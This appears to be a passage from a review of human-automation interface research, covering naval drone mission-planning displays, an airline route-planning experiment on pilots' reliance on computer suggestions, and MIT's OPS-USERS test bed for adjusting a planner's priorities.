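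The red boundary would be an obvious target for that objection because it merges weather, enemy weapons and fuel. Linegang and colleagues used their conflict model to interpret such criticism. They reasoned that experts would be harsher about features related to the planner's pre-programmed goals than about features related to goals the experts had stated themselves. The designers therefore planned to act on ordinary usability complaints and withhold judgement on features intended for the operator's new role.

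The idea behind this is sensible, because people often judge a new tool by how well it fits their old job, and the Navy wanted to change the job. The experts who already knew the planner were also more favourable, as one would expect if familiarity with automation made its information seem more relevant. But they may have had other reasons, such as having worked on the programme.

The critics may also have been right. A storm moves, a missile battery can switch on without warning, and a range limit changes as the drone burns fuel. These call for different responses, so an expert could reasonably want to keep them apart, however the planner treats them. The drill-down separates them, but only when the operator asks for it.

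The designers' interpretation makes it difficult for criticism to count against the display. If experts like the red boundary, that seems to support the design, but the model also predicted that they might dislike it. Linegang and colleagues could reply that their model predicts criticism will be concentrated on features related to pre-programmed goals. However, they used the model to interpret feedback they had already received. To test the prediction, they would need to classify every feature before showing it to anyone. If experts then criticized features related to explicit goals as much as those related to pre-programmed goals, that would count against the model.

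Even if the pattern appeared, it would not show that the disputed features were useful, because a bad feature related to a pre-programmed goal would also attract criticism. To test whether a feature is useful, researchers would have to give operators a mix of good and bad plans, with and without the feature, and measure how often they accepted the good ones.

### The missing trial

The 2006 paper reports no such experiment, but this should not count heavily against it, because it describes unfinished concepts from an early stage of the project. There was also some reason for optimism, because the experiments in other fields that Naikar reviewed had generally favoured ecological displays over existing ones, especially for unusual or complex tasks.

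That evidence doesn't transfer easily to MiDAS. Half of the ten research efforts in Naikar's main table concern process control, and only one concerns military command. Naikar and colleagues distinguish work governed mainly by physical laws, such as running a process plant, from work governed mainly by people's intentions and values. A display can show exactly how much water a heater can warm, because physical laws determine it, but no law determines how much risk of detection a photograph is worth. A surveillance mission involves both kinds of constraint, and the conflicts MiDAS was meant to reduce largely concern intentions and values.

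### A map of the domain does not show the planner's weights

An operator can know which boundary a detour avoids and still not know how much weight the planner gives to avoiding it. Suppose an imaginary planner chooses the route with the lowest score, counting one point for each kilometre and a penalty for each minute inside the blue boundary. The direct route is 60 km long and spends three minutes inside. The detour is 90 km long and stays outside, so it scores 90 whatever the penalty is.

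| Penalty per minute | Direct route today, 3 minutes exposed | Direct route in fog, 1 minute exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 + 45 = 105, so the planner chooses the detour | 60 + 15 = 75, so it chooses the direct route |
| 1,000 | 60 + 3,000 = 3,060, so it chooses the detour | 60 + 1,000 = 1,060, so it still chooses the detour |

Today the two settings produce the same route and the same picture on the screen, as would any penalty above 10. The operator can see that the planner is avoiding detection, but cannot tell whether a little fog will change the plan. If the operator thinks a minute of exposure should carry a penalty of only 5 points, the display also does not show how much the planner's penalty differs from that.

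This gap comes from the method. Linegang and colleagues state that their hierarchy represents all the information that constrains planning, but specialists disagree about whether people and automation belong in such a hierarchy. Naikar and colleagues explain that Vicente wanted it to describe the thing being controlled independently of any particular worker or automation. They would include an automated system's availability and capabilities, but leave its behaviour to the later phases of CWA. Under that rule, a hierarchy could include the Navy's route planner and what it can do, but omit the planner's penalty for exposure.

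Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, argues that work domain analysis must be extended to represent automated processes properly. Amelink therefore built a separate abstraction hierarchy for each level of control, from keeping an aircraft in the air up to coordinating joint missions. One test case was the design of SmartUAV, a system that controls several small drones from a laptop. The extra hierarchies showed how automation at a lower level affected the work at higher ones. They allow the analysis to include the planner's design, but a designer would still have to decide whether to display the planner's weights.

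Aptima's proposal did include an assessment of existing automation, to match the factors in human decisions with the data that the software could accept and produce. Linegang and colleagues also wanted operators to be able to adjust the planner's sensitivity to threats, which is an indirect way to discover its weights. In the example, the route switches once the operator cuts a penalty of 15 by just over a third, but a penalty of 1,000 has to be cut by more than 99%. An operator would learn a great deal about the planner this way, but it could take many attempts when several weights interact, and there may be no time for them during a mission.

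A designer can also add information about the automation to an ecological display. Chen and colleagues describe a process control simulation in which Furukawa and colleagues drew the system's intentions as dotted lines. Operators predicted the system's actions better with these lines than with an ecological display that lacked them. However, showing what a system is about to do does not show how it weighs one goal against another.

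### From MiDAS to COSMIC

Aptima planned to test MiDAS properly in the second phase of its Navy contract. According to Navy STTR, the company would develop the prototype for a more dynamic and unstructured environment, then connect it to a medium-fidelity simulation with enough automation to evaluate how it worked. The test could have answered several of the objections, particularly if it had included plans that operators should reject.

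If the test took place, its results do not appear to be public. In a 2010 review of interfaces for unmanned vehicles, Chen and colleagues described MiDAS as a tool for reducing conflicts between operators and planners, but they cited only the 2006 paper and gave no experimental results.

The project had a successor, the Collaborative Optimization System for Mixed-Initiative Control, or COSMIC. Hydro International's *US Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Contracts* describes it as a way for naval operators to coordinate many vehicles on large operations such as searching for mines. Aptima intended to connect it to Lockheed Martin's replanning software, reduce operators' workload and give the team a better shared picture of the mission.

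AFCEA reported that the Navy was considering COSMIC for its littoral combat ship, a warship that carries several kinds of unmanned vehicle. Steinberg, COSMIC's programme manager, said that MiDAS and COSMIC were providing a lot of insight into the human's role. But the researchers were still developing theories and prototype displays, and they needed another round of funding to build real controls.

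A map can leave out how long a vehicle will take to reach a place. In one of the problems they were studying, developers had considered a safe zone where vehicles could go when operators needed them out of danger. An aircraft and a surface vessel might be equally far from the zone on the map, but the vessel could take much longer to get there.

### Kilgore and Voshell's displays

Kilgore and Voshell (2014) took up this problem in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, work done at Charles River Analytics with Navy funding. They cite the MiDAS paper as an earlier application of ecological design to unmanned vehicles. They start from the premise that maps show spatial reasons well and other reasons badly. An operator can see on a map why a route bends around a threat, but not why the planner sent a distant drone when two others were much closer, because the map doesn't show that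 the distant one is faster or has a better sensor.

On a conventional screen, the operator would click on each vehicle, read its speed and equipment in a pop-up window, and remember them all to compare the vehicles. Kilgore and Voshell consider this slow and hard on the memory. Their criticism applies less to the MiDAS drill-down, which separates the parts of a boundary on a single map, but it applies to any display that hides important differences behind a series of clicks.

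In the alternative display, the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and its solidity shows how well its sensor suits the task. The best candidates stand out, and an operator can see at once if the nearest drone has an unsuitable sensor. But suppose one drone is four minutes away with a mediocre camera, and another is twelve minutes away with an excellent one. The icons still don't show how the planner weights the two factors, so the operator can't tell how many extra minutes its weights allow for a better picture.

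The fuel display divides a drone's tank into squares. It shows how much fuel each leg of the mission will use and marks the minimum reserve with a red line. If the operator adds an unexpected task, the display immediately shows the extra fuel required, and squares turn red if the task would use some of the reserve. The operator can then try a higher altitude or a lower speed and see the effect. This shows fuel much better than a boundary on a map does, although it still presents fuel mainly as a limit.

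A related display shows whether a vehicle that the planner offers to divert to a new task would still complete its original task within the period when it is useful. In one example, diverting vehicle A causes an acceptable delay, but diverting vehicle C makes it miss its deadline and disrupts vehicle B, which has to do a coordinated task at about the same time. Someone looking only at the two new routes could easily miss these problems.

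Kilgore and Voshell's treatment of lost communications is perhaps their most relevant idea for pre-programmed behaviour. Many displays mark only where and when a vehicle lost contact. The vehicle then follows its stored instructions, and different vehicles may continue their route, hold their heading or fly straight to an emergency landing site. Kilgore and Voshell's display shows the expected path, the vehicle's estimated progress along it, and where it would go if contact returned. The operator can therefore anticipate the effects of a rule that designers wrote in advance, instead of being surprised by them.

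Kilgore and Voshell refined their designs with experts and potential users. They said they were working on a formal evaluation and hoped its results would influence systems such as the Navy's Common Control Station. A later briefing by Ewart describes a different interface, CaSHMI, moving into the Common Control System, which is apparently the same programme as the Common Control Station. CaSHMI's designers aimed to match the display more closely to operators' tasks.

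Charles River Analytics has continued to work on displays for people who supervise autonomous vehicles. *Advanced Display Tools for Autonomous Teaming* (Mackenzie, 2023) describes TITAN, the company's project for the US Air Force Research Laboratory to develop and evaluate interfaces meant to show communications and task plans in context.

Supporters of ecological design have also become more open about its difficulties. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* acknowledges that attempts to apply the approach, including its authors' own, led to usability concerns and misconceptions. In *Exploring EID for Future ROV Capabilities*, Fay, Roberts and Stanton propose ecological displays for remotely operated underwater vehicles and present lower workload as a hypothesis.

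## Airline flight planning: the fuel-efficient route and the uncertain storm

More than ten years before MiDAS, a group at Ohio State University ran a trial that included both good and bad plans, which MiDAS seems never to have had. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a tool for changing an airliner's route in flight. Storms drift and airports close after take-off, so pilots often have to change routes, working with dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground.

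### One tool in three versions

The tool, called the Flight Planning Testbed, had two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its possible routes and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed every leg of a route with its altitude and expected turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, flying time, remaining fuel and distance. Each pilot used one of three versions:

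- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, then ask the computer for a route within those limits.
- In the automatic version, the computer also proposed a route at the start of each case, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation. The pilot could still sketch a route or ask for another.

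Layton and colleagues write that the computer searched for the shortest route within the limits, but Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the same experiment, write that it searched for the one that burned the least fuel. Either way, the computer treated the forecast as certain. If the forecast showed a gap between two storms, the computer treated it as clear air, however narrow it was.

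Pilots also considered that the forecast might be wrong. One said a pilot would wonder where it came from and how reliable it was. In the Navy model's terms, saving fuel was a pre-programmed goal and keeping a safe margin around the storm was an implicit one. The tool had no setting for distance from a storm, so pilots had no direct way to make the implicit goal explicit and had to draw the route themselves to get a margin.

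The pilots were all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version and spent about half of each three-hour session on training. Every pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's route, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
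| 2 | North of the storm, with a tailwind | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | The poor route between two storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | North of the storm, the shorter way | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

### Case 1: how close to pass

A flight from Portland to the Chicago area had a line of thunderstorms across its path, too tall to fly over. All 30 pilots planned a route north around it. Twenty of them had a version of the planning tool that could propose routes, and 18 of those accepted the computer's route, which turned back towards Chicago close to the storm. Of the other ten, who sketched their own routes, only two chose that route and six stayed further north.

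Layton and colleagues trace the difference to a single decision over Dupree, South Dakota. From there, a pilot could take a route towards Sioux Falls that passed close to the forecast storm, or continue to Redwood Falls and stay further from it. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to click on the next point, so they zoomed in and saw how close the Sioux Falls route came to the storm. That led them to consider what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the map of the whole country, saw that it seemed clear, checked the fuel and time, and accepted it.

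This explanation rests on what the pilots said and which displays they opened. A direct test would give pilots the finished route and have the map zoom in on Dupree automatically. If the close-up view is what matters, more of them should choose the wider route.

The researchers had overlooked the same thing. They predicted that computer suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not realise this applied to the first case until they saw the results.

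Layton and colleagues consider both the computer's route and the wider routes reasonable, so the pilots who accepted the computer's route didn't make a mistake. The computer was also better at choosing where to leave the original route. Two pilots who sketched their routes turned off later, which used more fuel.

### Case 2: a missed headwind

On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, pilots could pass north or south of another line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had a headwind and the northern route had a tailwind. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer went north.

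Here the planner's calculation included the wind, which several pilots had missed. Three sketchers never opened the wind map, and Layton and colleagues found that a number of pilots in the study did not know how to read wind charts.

That may not explain every southern route. Eight of the ten sketchers drew routes on both sides of the storm, so at least two of the four who went south had a northern route to compare with their choice. Perhaps they had drawn the northern route too far north to show its advantage, or preferred to pass the smaller storm.

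### Case 3: a gap between two storms

The researchers chose the third case because they knew the planner would propose a bad route. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the planner proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the planner proposed a western route that the researchers considered much more reasonable.

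The setting that sounds more cautious therefore produced the more dangerous route. The eastern route met the strict limits because the forecast showed the gap staying open, and the planner did not account for the chance that it would close.

Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the on-request group and one sketcher. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the on-request group. This suggests that the four in the automatic group did not simply accept the route they were given.

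One of the four compared the computer's eastern route with the original before looking at the weather. He then drew a western route, but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast up to 29,000 feet over its last third. He took the eastern route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this behaviour, because the pilots did generate and evaluate alternatives. Several pilots rejected the western route because of one bad feature, without comparing the two routes as a whole. They then accepted the computer's proposal without considering what would happen if the weather around it changed.

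The turbulence display was also a poor way to check that proposal. The planner had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so checking that route against the same forecast was bound to make it look good. A better check would use something the planner had not taken into account, such as how much of the gap would remain if each storm moved 20 miles.

Overreliance is not the whole problem, so making pilots do more of the planning may not solve it. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did all the planning himself. At Pueblo, Colorado, he chose to go to Amarillo rather than Tucumcari because it was further from a storm. From Amarillo he picked Wichita Falls, which led him to the gap. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole, though he too said afterwards that the western one was clearly better.

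Planning one leg at a time had helped pilots notice the danger in Case 1, but it misled this one. He had also looked at the forecast for an hour ahead while planning the beginning of the flight. The relevant map, of current weather, showed no storms south of Pueblo. Another sketcher routed the flight east around the entire storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

### How much the Case 3 counts can show

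In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. This matches the final counts of four and one, but the difference is only three pilots. If the design made no difference and five of those 20 pilots were going to choose the eastern route anyway, chance would divide them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

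The counts also changed during the project. In December 1991, after testing 27 of the 30 pilots, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten pilots in the automatic group, one of seven sketchers, and none of nine in the on-request group had chosen the bad route. The final count for the on-request group was three of ten. One more pilot could have raised that count by at most one, so the researchers must have reclassified some routes or miscounted.

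The fixed order of cases may also have affected the results. By the third case, pilots in the automatic group had already seen two sensible proposals, which could have made them more willing to accept the third. This resembles real use, where most proposals would be sensible, but the experiment cannot show how pilots would have treated the bad route if they had seen it first.

The Case 1 result is much stronger, because the difference between 18 of 20 and two of ten is far too large to be due to chance. Together, the two cases are good evidence that a finished route changes which route pilots choose, and weaker evidence about how often it leads them to choose a bad one.

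### Case 4: what is a margin worth?

The last case had no clear right answer. An isolated thunderstorm near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans, was moving slowly north-east. The northern route was shorter, but pilots' rule of thumb is to pass upwind of a storm, which here meant going south. The southern route took three minutes longer and burned 167 kg more fuel, about 2%. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude.

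A simple calculation shows how the planner and a careful pilot could disagree. Suppose the storm might drift across the northern route and force a late detour that burns an extra 1,000 kg, and let *p* be the chance of this. Counting only fuel, the southern route is better when

$$1000\,p > 167$$

or when *p* is above about 17%. A pilot who puts the chance at 25% should go south, and one who puts it at 10% should go north. The planner in effect sets *p* to zero, so it would choose the northern route even if the detour cost ten times as much.

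Pilots who agree on *p* could still disagree about how bad it would be to fly through the edge of a storm. Layton and colleagues could not tell whether their pilots differed in their understanding of the weather, their priorities or their training. They conclude that people should be able to create their own alternatives even when the computer offers suggestions.

### Brittle tools and the person in the loop

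Layton and colleagues call the planner's performance in Case 3 brittle, meaning it worked in the situations its designers had prepared for and failed outside them. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, lists four causes of brittleness. Designers may fail to anticipate a situation, deliberately use too simple a model of the task, misjudge how their system will behave, or make a mistake in building it. Global Hawk's taxi speed is an example of the first. The Testbed fits the second, because its designers knew that forecasts were uncertain but left that uncertainty out of the planner's reasoning.

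The usual safeguard is to keep a person "in the loop" by leaving the final decision to someone who can spot a bad proposal. Smith and McCoy consider this principle of very limited value by itself, because pilots, like designers, make mistakes. The results support this view. Sketching was associated with fewer choices of the bad route in Case 3, but also with more wasted fuel and time in Case 2.

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith concludes from the pilot and dispatcher results that an early suggestion influences how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the routes. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

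Dispatchers at work also have less time to examine a route than the participants in these experiments did. In *Managing variability*, Munro and Mogford found that dispatchers at three US airlines planned fuel alongside other tasks and were often interrupted as a result.

### When nobody has the whole picture

The same group later studied flights whose plans depended on information split among several people. In *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System*, Smith, McCoy and Orasanu describe a Boeing 727 flying from Dallas to Miami. The dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms and arranged with the captain to go around it along Florida's east coast. Air traffic control approved the change, but the controller of the next sector refused it because the east coast was congested. That controller did not have the weather information behind the new route.

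The aircraft went back to its original route and ended up south of the storms, low on fuel. Miami was closed, and its usable alternative airports were either stormy or on the far side of the weather. The dispatcher, who was handling about 30 other flights, thought he had settled the matter and did not notice that the aircraft had changed back. The aircraft eventually flew through the line of storms, in severe turbulence, and landed at Miami. The controller was right about the traffic and the dispatcher was right about the storm, but neither had enough information to judge the whole plan.

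Airlines faced a similar problem when they gained more freedom to choose routes. From 1992, they could ask the US aviation authority to approve routes other than its preferred ones. One airline made more than 15,000 requests in a year and reported that the approved routes saved an estimated 13.4 million pounds (about 6,000 tonnes) of fuel. A second programme, in 1995, let airlines file many routes without asking first, but dispatchers did not receive the traffic information they needed to choose well.

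One dispatcher compared the new arrangement to "shooting ducks in the dark". Another described filing flights at 35,000 or 39,000 feet and having controllers hold them between 23,000 and 27,000, where jets burn more fuel. A planner that treated the requested altitude as certain would make the same kind of mistake as one that treated the storm forecast as certain.

### When to show the suggestion

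The Testbed experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of timing. The on-request and automatic versions used the same route-finder but differed in whether the pilot had to ask for the first route. They produced similar results in the first three cases. However, some pilots in the on-request group asked early, after only a brief look at the weather, and no version withheld the computer's route until the pilot had formed an opinion.

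Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, came closer to testing this. They asked 32 professional pilots to choose where to divert a simulated Airbus A320, using one of four versions of a tablet tool. The first recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, starting in normal flight. The third did both, and the fourth did neither.

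The tool based its recommendations on a weighted sum, which left out some things that pilots considered important. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport while the aircraft was on its way there, and the tool recommended Hanover. Hanover is the usual alternative and has good ground connections to Hamburg, but the tool did not account for other traffic. In the real event behind the scenario, so many flights diverted to Hanover that it filled up.

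In the Hamburg scenario, 31 of the 32 pilots considered options of their own. The versions differed more after an engine failure, where the researchers had intended the recommendation to be good. Six pilots with highlights alone came up with their own options, compared with two pilots with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous highlights helped pilots think beyond the limits of the tool, and that pilots decided faster with both highlights and recommendations.

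These groups were even smaller than those in the Testbed experiment. The researchers also told pilots beforehand that the AI ignored anything missing from its table, which would encourage them to look for gaps. That warning might belong in a real tool, but it makes the study a weaker test of whether pilots notice gaps unprompted.

In a thesis on AI decision support, Zhang suggests introducing recommendations towards the end of the decision process. One way is to have people choose first and then show them the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues note that this has worked in other studies, but that users dislike it and get no help with their first choice. Highlights avoid that problem by giving pilots information before there is anything to recommend.

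Layton and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the computer finds the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot chooses between them. This would keep the computer's advantage in Case 2, where pilots wasted fuel, and give pilots a reason to examine the storm more closely. However, they could still consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

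They also recommend displays that combine related information. Pilots in the experiment had to open separate displays for wind, precipitation and turbulence, and some forgot one or confused the forecast with the current weather. A combined display could show precipitation and turbulence at different altitudes along each route, clearly mark the time shown on the weather map, and animate the weather over the whole flight. The computer could also warn the pilot about a route that passed too close to a developing storm, or not suggest it at all.

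Some current products offer dispatchers several choices. In Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, Zoran Savic describes software that recommends multiple solutions. Skywise (2026) describes a tool that compares routes on attributes such as fuel burn, distance, cost, time and payload. The cargo airline Kalitta Air tested it on a route from Brussels to Cincinnati. A dispatcher could use these figures to catch a costly detour like those in Case 2, but could not tell from them that a route depended on a narrow gap between two storms staying open.

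## OPS-USERS: letting the operator change what the planner optimizes

A pilot using the Flight Planning Testbed could reject the computer's route but could not add distance from a storm to what the computer optimized. OPS-USERS, a later test bed from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Aurora Flight Sciences, lets operators change what the planner optimizes during a mission. The name stands for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where "UxVs" means unmanned vehicles of any kind.

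At first the designers fixed the weights in the planner's objective function, and operators could not change them. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of the participants in an early experiment found the planner frustrating. One complained that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do". The thesis describes controls meant to address that complaint and an experiment that tested whether they helped.

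### One operator and four vehicles

The operator supervises a fixed-wing drone, a robot helicopter, a robot boat and an armed drone. Together the vehicles search an area of land and sea for moving targets, track the ones they find, and destroy hostile ones when orders allow. The operator labels each target hostile, friendly or unknown and must approve every missile launch. The operator can also mark an area on the map for the vehicles to search, but cannot order a particular vehicle to search it.

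The vehicles decide by auction which of them will do each task. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes an algorithm with two phases. Each vehicle first picks the tasks that would most raise its own plan's score, and bids the amount of each increase. The vehicles then compare bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. The phases repeat until no two vehicles hold the same task. For example, tracking a target on the helicopter's route might add 8 points to the helicopter's plan but only 3 to the fixed-wing drone's, because the drone would have to drop another task to get there. The helicopter would then win the task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, planning takes less than a second.

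When the planner finds a plan that scores at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashes. Pressing it opens a screen with three schedules side by side: the current one in grey, the planner's proposal in green, and a working copy in blue that the operator can edit. Each has a diagram showing how much area the vehicles would search and what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out. The operator can drag a neglected task into the blue schedule, and the planner tries to fit it in. The blue schedule's diagram then changes, so the operator can see what would be lost by adding the task before accepting it.

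Cummings, How and colleagues found that human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, though not significantly on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. But dragging tasks is slow for an operator who disagrees with the planner's general priorities, because the planner will keep proposing schedules based on its own weights and the operator will have to correct each one.

### Five priorities

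The planner's original objective function favored assigning as many tasks as possible, weighted by importance, and moving vehicles quickly between tasks. Clare and colleagues replaced it with five quantities that the operator could switch on and off.

| Priority | Effect when on | Weight on | Weight off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | Vehicles explore as much unsearched area as they can. They ignore search tasks the operator has drawn and stop actively tracking known targets. | 1.0 | 0.05 |
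| Search and loiter tasks | Vehicles search where the operator has asked, and the armed drone circles where the operator has asked. | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Target tracking | Vehicles track as many known targets as possible. | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Hostile destruction | The armed drone goes after hostile targets that another vehicle is tracking. | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fuel efficiency | Vehicles fly or sail more slowly and refuel less often. | 1.0 | 0.05 |

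A priority that the operator has switched off keeps a small weight of 0.05, so it can still break a tie. A drone with no better task may track a target even when tracking is off, because doing so slightly raises the plan's score. That would be unacceptable for missile strikes, so the weight for destruction drops to zero when it is switched off.

The designers chose on-off switches instead of sliders because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, a bias that psychologists call anchoring. However, the switches don't let operators specify that one priority matters half as much as another.

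### How one switch changes the plan

According to Clare, the simulated aircraft fly 1.6 times as fast at top speed as at cruising speed but burn fuel 2.5 times as fast. Covering a given distance at top speed therefore takes about 1.56 times as much fuel (2.5 ÷ 1.6).

A simplified planner might count only tracking and fuel, and choose the plan with the highest weighted sum. In this example, tracking is on, and the aircraft can track all five targets at top speed but only four at cruising speed.

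| Plan | Tracking score | Fuel score | Total with fuel off | Total with fuel on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.0 + 0.032 = 1.032 | 1.0 + 0.64 = 1.64 |
| Cruising speed | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.80 |

The planner proposes top speed when fuel efficiency is off, but when it is on, the planner proposes cruising speed and drops a target. The switch occurs when fuel efficiency has a weight of about 0.56, at which the 0.36 gain in fuel score, once weighted, offsets the 0.2 loss in tracking.

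Now suppose the operator's orders are to track every target closely and, as a second priority, to save fuel. Switching on both seems the obvious way to pass this on, but it gives them equal weight, and the planner drops a target to save fuel. In this simplified case the operator would do better to leave fuel off. The planner would then keep all five targets, and would still choose the slower speed whenever that cost it nothing in tracking, because 0.05 is enough to break a tie. (The real test bed was less subtle. The fuel weight also set the vehicles' speed directly, on a scale from maximum to cruising, so with fuel off they would have travelled at close to top speed regardless.)

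Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence either. The fuel score here can vary only between 0.64 and 1, while the tracking score can fall to zero. Three of the 20 people who used the switches in Clare's experiment noticed that the planner seemed to favour some priorities over others, although they had been told the weights were the same. Clare suggests the planner's performance or design may have been at fault. A difference in range would give the same impression even if the planner was working perfectly.

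### The experiment

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested the switches with 30 students and researchers, only one of whom had military experience. Ten used the original fixed objective function, ten could switch on one priority at a time, and ten could switch on any combination.

Everyone carried out two 20-minute missions, each with ten hidden targets. In one, the orders stayed the same throughout: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes:

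- **Start:** cover as much area as possible to find targets. Tracking matters little. Destroy nothing.
- **5 minutes:** search the south-east and south-west, then track known targets. Destroy nothing.
- **10 minutes:** track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets.
- **15 minutes:** destroy all hostile targets.

The table gives averages from Clare's thesis, with the result under stable orders first and changing orders second.

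| Measure | Fixed | One priority | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 61%, 60% | 62%, 61% | 64%, 63% |
| Targets found | 72%, 90% | 87%, 91% | 84%, 89% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 80%, 70% | 75%, 85% | 95%, 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled | 40%, 47% | 63%, 77% | 65%, 90% |
| Share of time busy | 40%, 45% | 43%, 46% | 39%, 41% |
| Confidence in own plans (1 to 5) | 2.6, 2.6 | 2.9, 2.8 | 3.7, 3.2 |
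| Rating of own performance (1 to 5) | 2.8, 3.0 | 3.1, 3.2 | 3.9, 3.7 |

Clare and colleagues found no significant difference between the interfaces in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. This does not rule out a difference. Their test for targets found combined the two missions, but under stable orders people with the fixed function found noticeably fewer. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the main order, people who could choose one priority found seven targets on average, compared with about six for each of the other groups.

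People who could choose any combination did better on both measures of situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on). They answered more questions correctly than people with the fixed function, and more of them acted on messages identifying an unknown target as friendly or hostile. Clare and colleagues think that choosing priorities kept operators more involved with the mission's goals. But the numbers are small. The scores seem to come from two questions per person per mission. If so, 95% and 70% amount to one and six wrong answers out of 20.

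Clare also warns that the study ran many statistical tests, roughly 36. Even if the interfaces made no difference, about two of those tests should be significant at the usual 5% level. With a stricter threshold that allows for this, the higher ratings of confidence and performance remain significant, but the advantage in situation awareness does not.

**Workload.** The switches did not save time. People spent about as long on the schedule screen with each of the three interfaces, were busy for a similar share of the mission, and gave similar ratings of how busy they felt. Clare had expected the switches to save time because an operator who could change the planner's priorities would have fewer schedules to correct.

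The evidence of a lighter workload comes from how quickly people responded to prompts, a way to estimate their spare attention. Response times did not differ between the interfaces under stable orders, but under changing orders they differed on two of the four prompts. Just under four minutes in, people with the fixed function took an average of 22 seconds to answer a question, while the other two groups took about 9. Near the end, the averages were 11.5 seconds with the fixed function, 10.2 with one priority and 6.2 with any combination.

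A flaw in the interface may explain part of the first gap. During the first ten minutes the orders forbade strikes, but people with the fixed function could not stop the planner from proposing them. Each time it did, a window opened, and the only way to refuse was to press a button that also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten pressed it at least once, and nine at least twice. Many never changed the labels back, so Clare excluded that group's figures for destroyed targets in that mission. The extra windows could easily have slowed people down, but they cannot explain the poorer relabelling under stable orders, when strikes were allowed from the start.

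The interface that allowed only one priority at a time had the clearest drawbacks. Its users changed priorities an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine priorities, and four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction. Three users destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other two groups did. The planner proposed a strike only if the operator had selected destruction as the priority, and the operator then had to approve the launch, so each operator had two chances to avoid the mistake. Clare suggests that frequent switching may have made errors more likely, but also mentions inexperience, training and poor design as possible causes.

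Operators who could combine priorities rated their own performance higher, although their mission results were not significantly better. They were no more satisfied with the planner's proposals than the other operators. More confidence is welcome when a plan is good, but it could also make an operator less likely to check a bad one, and the experiment included no deliberately bad plans.

Nor did the switches make the planner easy to understand. One person who could combine priorities wrote: "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Another participant could not see why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed to be idle. More than half of all participants wanted to assign vehicles themselves. Clare points out that the planner may have known things that they did not, such as that a vehicle would soon need fuel. OPS-USERS treats refuelling as a hard constraint, so no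 choice of priorities would have put that vehicle to work, and the schedule screen did not give the reason. (A later system, IMPACT, displays reasons for its recommendations.)

The experiment also does not show why the switches helped, if they did. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that participants may just have set better weights than the original designers had. If so, the designers could get the same benefit by setting better weights in advance, at least for missions whose orders do not change.

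### Six planners who also counted risk

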